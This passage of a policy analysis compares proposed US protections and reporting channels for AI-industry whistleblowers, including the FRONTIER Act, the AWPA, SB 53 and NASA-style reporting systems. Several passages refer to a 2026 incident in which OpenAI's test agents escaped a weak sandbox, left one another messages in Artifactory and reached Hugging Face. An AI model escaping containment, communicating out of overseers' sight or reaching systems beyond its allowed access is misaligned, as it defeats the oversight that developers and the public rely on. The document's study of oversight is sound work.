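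The FRONTIER Act would provide a separate confidential channel for reporting catastrophic risks that have not yet caused an incident, including risks from models used inside the company. Only large developers could use it. They would send the government their own summaries of these risks every three months, but an employee who thought a summary left out a risk, such as a weak sandbox, would have no equivalent channel for reporting it.

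An employee might also tell an auditor. The bill would require large developers to give an outside auditor access to their staff once a year, and the very largest to give a licensed verification organisation similar access for ongoing assessments. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Speaking frankly to its assessors might be the fastest way to get a dangerous model stopped, but the bill would not protect an employee from dismissal for doing so.

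State law would fill part of this gap. California's section 1102.5 covers reports of federal violations to any government agency, so it would protect a worker who told the Under Secretary that her company had broken the FRONTIER Act. New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act would protect her if she reported a substantial and specific danger to the same office. In a state without such a law, she could still report to a competent federal office, but she would have little protection beyond its confidentiality.

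### The four proposals compared

The table assumes that the defence bill amendment follows the AWPA, as Sayidali and colleagues describe it.

| Proposal | Outside recipients | What a worker may report | Protection from retaliation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWPA | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress; CAISI probably not | Security lapses, federal violations, poor responses to serious dangers | Yes | House version in committee, June 2026 |
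| Defence bill amendment | As in the AWPA | As in the AWPA | Yes | Proposed June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, section 113 | As in the AWPA, with CAISI as a regulator | Federal violations, and the matters that civil servants may report | Yes | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | New Under Secretary | Critical safety incidents | None | Introduced July 2026; a member sought a committee vote for September |

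Like the contractors' bill, any of these proposals that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Would California's protections survive?

A federal law can preempt state laws, meaning states can no longer enforce them. Gitau and colleagues list a December 2025 letter in which a coalition that included whistleblower groups supported the AWPA and opposed federal preemption.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risks. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause, but does not mention the employee protections in any of them.

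The bill's wording should leave SB 53's ban on retaliation in force. Its clauses on transparency and incidents cover disclosure and reporting "by a developer", and its clause on auditing covers assessments by outsiders. None of them covers a rule against firing an employee for what she disclosed herself. A developer would cite the sponsors' summary to argue that Congress meant to displace SB 53 as a whole. The employee has the better argument, but she would have to make it in court after losing her job.

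SB 53's anonymous internal process is less secure. A company must send an employee monthly updates on its investigation of her report, and the federal clause covers a developer's disclosures to the state, the public or any "other person" about how it manages catastrophic risks. A company could argue that the updates are such disclosures and that it no longer has to send them. That would be an odd result for a transparency bill, but the wording leaves room for the argument.

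Employees would also lose some of their current grounds for reporting. SB 53 lets them report breaches of its rules for developers, and the FRONTIER Act would probably replace most of those rules. This might do little harm in California, because the federal bill would also require large developers to follow their published frameworks, and section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal law. The bill expressly preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act would all remain. New York's new AI office could still receive protected warnings from workers, but it would probably stop receiving the developer reports it would need to check those warnings.

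The Great American AI Act draft went further and would have banned, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. SB 53's ban on retaliation might still have survived, because firing someone isn't model development. The draft also posed less risk to workers because section 113 would have given them a federal replacement for lost state protections. The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower, but it has no expiry date and the bill offers no replacement.

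### The case for and against the FRONTIER Act's approach

Trahan's office says the preemption clause matches the functions that the federal government would take over. That is a reasonable defence as far as developers' duties go. One federal office could compare incidents at every company, which would be hard for three state offices with different forms and deadlines. Supporters could add that independent auditors with access to staff and records would find many problems without anyone having to risk their career.

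The SEC's experience makes that last argument doubtful. Bullock and Arnold note that the agency has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, although it supervises a heavily audited industry. They conclude that AI whistleblowers will remain a key source of information no matter how much the government can learn in other ways. They also argue that a ban on retaliation burdens companies very little, because it does not delay a product or prescribe a safety practice. If they are right, the burden on developers would be a poor reason to omit the ban.

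The sponsors' summary gives no reason for the omission. The reason may be procedural. House leaders sent the AWPA to the Committee on Education and Workforce, which handles employment law. Adding a Labor Department procedure to a bill about AI oversight might have brought in another committee and slowed the bill down. Wanting to avoid that delay would be understandable in the week of the OpenAI disclosure, but members could still restore section 113 by amendment.

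Another amendment might help employees without mentioning them. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted new wording on containment after the Hugging Face break-in and a committee vote in September. If Congress required developers to keep models in a secure environment during testing, a weak sandbox could become a violation of federal law. The engineer in California could then report it under section 1102.5 without having to prove that it endangered anyone.

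### The White House Accord

While these bills were pending, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord came with December deadlines for forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors.

Safety teams and auditors could both become useful recipients for warnings, but a voluntary agreement cannot make retaliation illegal or add a recipient to a statute. A worker who reported to either would need protection from an existing law.

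The internal team is the safer choice. If its members have authority to investigate misconduct, section 1102.5 would protect a California employee who reported a violation to them, and section 806 would protect staff of a listed company who reported fraud. SB 53 would protect a warning about a catastrophic danger if both the person giving it and the team member receiving it were covered employees.

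These laws cover reports to an outside auditor less clearly. He is not a government agency or the worker's supervisor, and California's laws protect internal reports to people with authority over the worker or to fellow employees. Under section 806, she could argue that he was "working for the employer", but he would also need authority over misconduct, and a contract to check technical controls might not give him that. Before she tells an auditor about the sandbox, she should ask her company to confirm in writing that she may, or take the same warning to the safety team first.

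## Proposals for a designated recipient, and the evidence on what makes one work

A designated recipient is a body that a law or agreement names to receive warnings about AI. Having one would spare workers much of the guesswork about where to report. Lawyers, campaigners and legislators have suggested a government office with technical staff, a safety institute, state attorneys general, an independent hotline, licensed auditors and, as a last resort, the public.

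A good recipient would have the expertise to understand a warning, the power to act on it, and independence from the company and its political allies. It would keep the worker's name confidential, and the law would protect workers who report to it. None of the proposals meets all five criteria, though some would work much better together than alone.

### What AI workers think of the channels they have

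The evidence on what makes a designated recipient work is thin, and most of it comes from AIWI, which campaigns for better channels. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, reports that every respondent from a frontier lab in a 2025 AIWI survey had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The article doesn't say how many people answered. People who distrust official channels may be more likely to fill in a whistleblowing group's survey, so the result can't show how common this view is across the industry.

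Wilson and colleagues quote one employee who knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Another thought an anonymous tip to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred "more direct and structured channels if they existed".

Internal channels have similar problems. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the insiders interviewed didn't know of or understand their company's whistleblowing system, though it gives no numbers. One former insider said that managers would automatically find out if an employee took the whistleblowing training. AIWI has since designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at six large developers but hasn't yet published the results.

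Most whistleblowers seem to try official routes before the press. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many of them, writes that they usually come to the media only after raising a concern informally and then trying an official channel. Similarly, AIWI cites a 2021 SEC report in which three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to fix the problem inside their company, though that figure covers only people whose information led to a successful case.

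### How NASA collects warnings from pilots

The best-known model for a new recipient comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

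The FAA, the aviation regulator, started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

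A pilot's report includes a strip with her name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report, call her if they need more detail, and send the strip back with a date stamp as proof that she reported. They remove identifying details before they store or share the report, and they alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. The FAA may not use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets a few other conditions.

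An AI version would face some difficulties that NASA's system doesn't. Pilots often report their own mistakes, and the FAA can reward them by waiving a penalty. An engineer who reports her employer's decision mainly needs protection from her employer, which NASA's system does not provide. Removing her name would also conceal her identity less well than it does a pilot's, because only a handful of people may know about a particular test. Most importantly, NASA can pass a warning to the FAA, which can ground an aircraft, but the United States has no comparable regulator for frontier AI.

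### A government office with technical staff

LawAI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law set up a hotline or a government office to receive warnings. It cites laws for railroad and trucking workers that require an agency to create a process for reporting security problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, also describes secure and possibly anonymous channels for reporting to a company's board or a designated government body.

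The engineer with the weak sandbox would send her account to this office through a secure form. Its staff would ask her questions, decide whether the danger was plausible, and either act themselves or pass the report to an agency that could.

LawAI suggested the Commerce Department's export control bureau as a host because the Biden administration had chosen it to collect safety information from frontier developers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind that plan, so the bureau is now a less obvious choice. The office that the FRONTIER Act would create is a better candidate, provided Congress also protects workers who write to it.

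Finding qualified staff would be hard. Ganz and Koch argue that an office that receives a report about a model helping with biological weapons must be able to understand the claim, test it and decide what to do. They wrote in November 2025 that California's Attorney General had announced plans to hire an AI expert. That is a good start, but one person is unlikely to know both virology and network security.

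The office would also need staff to sort the reports it receives. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, draws on interviews with four federal agencies and six organisations chosen for their experience, so it is better at identifying problems than at measuring how common they are. SEC officials told the GAO that two people had sent more than 14,000 tips in fiscal year 2024. The tax agency, the IRS, had received hundreds of purely speculative claims in a year. Both agencies pay rewards, which probably attract some of these tips, so an AI office that paid none might receive fewer.

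A recipient without powers might file reports without acting on them. Even the SEC, which has strong powers, probably acts on only a small share of its tips, so a worker can't assume that her report will lead to action. The SEC received about 25,000 tips from whistleblowers in fiscal year 2024, or roughly 11,000 excluding those from two prolific senders. GAO counts 47 people who received rewards that year. This comparison understates how often the SEC acts, because rewards usually come years after a tip and only in cases with penalties above $1 million.

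Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the office to reply by set deadlines, forward serious reports to agencies with the power to act on them, and publish how many reports led to action. The EU's AI Office already promises to reply to whistleblowers within set times.

The office would also need to be able to confirm that a worker had contacted it. GAO notes that tax confidentiality law stops the IRS from telling the Labor Department that a worker gave it information, even though she may need to prove this in her retaliation case. A dated receipt like NASA's would solve the problem.

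### A safety institute with a formal intake role

AIWI presents the EU AI Office's channel as a template for American regulators. CAISI could copy the channel's secure inbox and deadlines, but none of the main federal bills would give CAISI the job of receiving whistleblower reports.

CAISI has no power over developers, but NASA's record suggests that this need not disqualify it as a recipient, since NASA has no power over airlines either. However, aviation also has a regulator that can act on the reports, and frontier AI does not. Until Congress creates one, CAISI could receive workers' reports but would have no such regulator to pass them to.

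CAISI also lacks the independence that made pilots willing to trust NASA. Congress could require CAISI to keep the names of workers who report to it from political appointees, and let an inspector general check that it does.

The British institute could become a recipient more easily, because ministers can add it to the list of prescribed persons by order, without a new Act of Parliament, if it is not already listed for the relevant subjects. Workers could then report to it without meeting the conditions that apply to telling the press.

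### State attorneys general in federal law

Gitau and colleagues published their amendments to the AWPA in July 2026 for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a research group. The amendments would let workers report violations of state AI laws as well as federal ones. They would also add state attorneys general and regulators to the list of recipients, because a state official is the natural person to tell about a breach of state law. Gitau and colleagues admit that mixing state and federal law would create legal complications, but they limit the change to state laws about AI.

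State attorneys general can investigate and sue companies, and they don't answer to the President. Their main weakness is a lack of expertise. California's attorney general must run a whistleblower hotline and refer the calls it receives, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the hotline is for possible violations of law and breaches of duty to shareholders or employees. If someone called about a danger that broke no law, the operator might not know where to refer them.

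Adding fifty state offices to the federal ones could also confuse people. Specialists GAO interviewed said the cost of legal advice can already deter workers from reporting. LawAI thinks a single default channel would make reporting easier. It suggests Congress could protect only reports made through that channel, which would also reassure companies about their trade secrets.

Protecting only reports made to a single office would be a mistake for ordinary warnings, because a worker would have no protected alternative if that office ignored her or came under political pressure. Congress could instead name one default office, protect reports to any government body, and require officials to forward reports that reach the wrong place. It could require a single channel only for the most sensitive material, such as model weights or instructions for making a weapon.

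### An independent hotline or ombudsman

The "Right to Warn" letter asked for an independent organisation with relevant expertise to be one of the recipients of whistleblowers' reports. Such a body could compare reports from people who don't know about one another. Wilson and colleagues describe how ten more Boeing employees went public after the whistleblower Joshua Dean died. Each had seen safety hazards without knowing about the others, so Boeing could more easily dismiss them one at a time. Psst.org, a nonprofit that helped write Wilson and colleagues' report, lets people deposit what they know "like pieces of a puzzle".

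But an independent body has no power to stop a test, and American law gives workers little reason to contact one. Wilson and colleagues class a report to anyone outside the company and government as public disclosure. A worker who reports to a nonprofit may therefore have no more protection than one who calls a newspaper.

Companies may not welcome such groups either. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI campaigned for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems.

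Congress could solve the legal problem by creating an official ombudsman for AI outside the executive branch. It already lets contractors' employees report to the GAO, which works for Congress. An AI ombudsman could be similarly independent, but it would need technical staff and a right to an answer from the agencies it wrote to.

### Third Opinion

Some workers don't know whether they have anything to report. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched a service for them in December 2024, which OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) describes as a way to get anonymous advice from independent experts. The process in AIWI's *Third Opinion* works like this:

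1. The worker writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify her or her company.
2. She submits it through Tor, software that hides where a user is connecting from. The service doesn't store email addresses, so she has to log in again to check for replies.
3. Staff help her refine the question and choose experts who have no meaningful ties to her company.
4. Experts who accept the confidentiality terms answer, and staff pass messages between them and the worker.
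5. She decides what to do next. The service deletes the exchange after 21 days without activity.

The engineer could ask how well a developer should isolate agents while testing their hacking skills, or which warning signs should stop a test, but she couldn't mention that her company's agents were leaving one another messages in Artifactory. The answer may be vague if her question is too general, and adding detail could identify her to any colleague who saw it. Answers can also take several weeks. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face about six weeks after the first escape, so an engineer who wrote in at once might have had an answer before then, but with little time to use it.

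Third Opinion gives its users no legal protection against retaliation. AIWI relies on secrecy to protect them, but acknowledges that it can't guarantee anonymity. If an American employer identified a user and fired her, she would probably be in the same legal position as someone who had spoken to a reporter.

A worker who asks a general question and leaves out confidential information is less likely to break her contract or reveal a trade secret. But she may also have a weaker claim to have made a protected disclosure, because the question reveals nothing about her company. British law, for example, protects disclosures of information, and a question about good practice might not contain any.

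She would be safer taking the details to a lawyer, because legal privilege would normally keep the conversation confidential. Third Opinion can introduce her to an organisation that offers privileged legal advice.

If several experts said that a test like hers was dangerous, their answers could still help her show later that her belief was reasonable. She would have to save the answers herself before the service deleted them.

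AIWI's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* recommends a safe way for whistleblowers to get outside technical and legal help. Wilson and colleagues also propose protecting people who connect a whistleblower with that help. Both changes make sense, because checking a concern with an expert first should reduce mistaken reports.

### Licensed outside auditors

Workers might find it easiest to report to an outside auditor who visits their company regularly. LawAI mentions SB 813, a California proposal under which private standards organisations would regulate AI and would each need a plan for enforcing whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would be a federal counterpart.

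The engineer would describe the sandbox to an assessor, who could ask for the logs and report to the government without naming her. The assessor should have the expertise to understand the problem. But if the company pays for the assessment and can choose another firm next year, the assessor has a reason not to upset the company. Assessors would be more independent if the government assigned them to companies or limited a company's freedom to replace them.

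The assessor may need protection too. Ganz and Koch say that legislators removed outside evaluators from SB 53's protections at the last minute, so a confidentiality agreement could stop an evaluator from taking a serious concern even to the developer's board. Gitau and colleagues would extend the AWPA to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also bar a developer from retaliating against people it doesn't employ, for example by ending a tester's access. Without these changes, an auditor might be afraid to pass on an engineer's warning, even if the law protected the engineer for giving it.

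### Protection for going public

Gitau and colleagues would protect a worker who goes to the press, the research community or the general public in any of these situations:

- She has reported internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- She reasonably believes that other channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

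They exclude classified information. They argue that the AWPA would otherwise leave workers to choose between official channels that may not work and a public warning with no protection. They call protection for going straight to the public unprecedented in the United States. The main federal laws for private-sector workers do lack it, but federal employees such as Robert MacLean have had it for decades.

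The proposal resembles the EU's rule on public disclosure but is looser in one respect. Under the first condition, a worker who had told her manager but no authority could go to a newspaper after "a reasonable period", which Gitau and colleagues don't define. Congress could set a deadline, and make it shorter for dangers that could grow quickly.

If this had been law in summer 2026, an OpenAI engineer who reported the first escape in late May could have argued that the decision to continue the test on 27 June showed that her company would not act. That would have given her a decent case for going to the press, and a better one if she had also told a government office and heard nothing back.

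The main objection to wider disclosure is that it could spread dangerous details and trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold defend the AWPA's narrower list of recipients as a way to protect companies' secrets.

Similar concerns shaped SB 53. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, says that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies.

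The exclusion for classified information only partly answers this objection, because most of the information a private laboratory holds isn't classified, including its model weights and its methods for getting around safeguards. AIWI's earlier proposal for SB 53 would have protected public disclosures of trade secrets only if the scale of the risk or the public interest justified them. A clearer rule would protect disclosing only the details a worker reasonably needs to show that the danger exists. She could then tell a reporter that a model gives effective help with biological weapons, but not publish the instructions.

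A whistleblower could take the full evidence to a government office equipped to receive it securely. Wilson and colleagues propose extending the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to cover reports of significant public risks, so that she could do this even if the danger broke no law. Classified evidence would have to go to officials with the right clearance, such as an inspector general.

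Better official channels would probably also lead to fewer public disclosures. If most whistleblowers treat the press as a last resort, a company that worries about leaks has good reason to support an office that responds to reports.

### How the proposals compare

The table's assessment of each American proposal is based on its supporters' description. The last column shows how far the law, as of December 2026, protects a private-sector worker who reports to each recipient.

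| Recipient | Expertise | Power to act | Independence | Confidentiality | Legal protection now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government office | Depends on hiring | Depends on Congress | Open to political pressure | Good, if the law guarantees it | No such office exists yet |
| CAISI | Strong | None | Weak, with officials moving to the White House | No published promise | Clear in New York, uncertain elsewhere |
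| State attorneys general | Limited | Can investigate and sue over breaches of law | Independent of the White House | Good in California | Good in some states |
| Independent hotline | Can be strong | None | Strong, if companies don't fund it | Strong, especially through a lawyer | Little or none |
| Licensed auditors | Strong | Can refer a danger to government | Weak, if the company chooses and pays them | Depends on the contract | Uncertain |
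| The press | Varies | Public pressure only | Usually strong | Reporters protect sources, but details may identify them | None under the main statutes |

The most promising arrangement would divide the work as aviation does. A body with technical staff and no power to punish would receive warnings, give each worker a dated receipt, and pass warnings of serious danger to a regulator that could stop a test. Workers who distrusted the federal government could still report to state attorneys general. If nobody acted by a fixed deadline, the worker could go public without losing her protection.

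Even this arrangement would not help workers too frightened to use it. Gitau and colleagues point out that many AI employees depend on their employer for a visa, so losing a job could mean having to leave the country. Their amendments would let a worker who credibly showed that retaliation had put her immigration status at risk stay and keep working for up to two years, or longer if her complaint was still pending. The amendments would also treat a dismissal within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise, and would ban contracts that discourage reports.

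Workers need this help because few of them win a formal ruling. According to GAO, OSHA found reasonable cause to believe an employer had retaliated in only 23 cases in fiscal year 2023, while another 868 ended in settlements. GAO doesn't compare these numbers with total complaints, so they don't show a worker's chance of success. But they suggest that a worker who gets something from her complaint will usually get a settlement, which may not include her old job.
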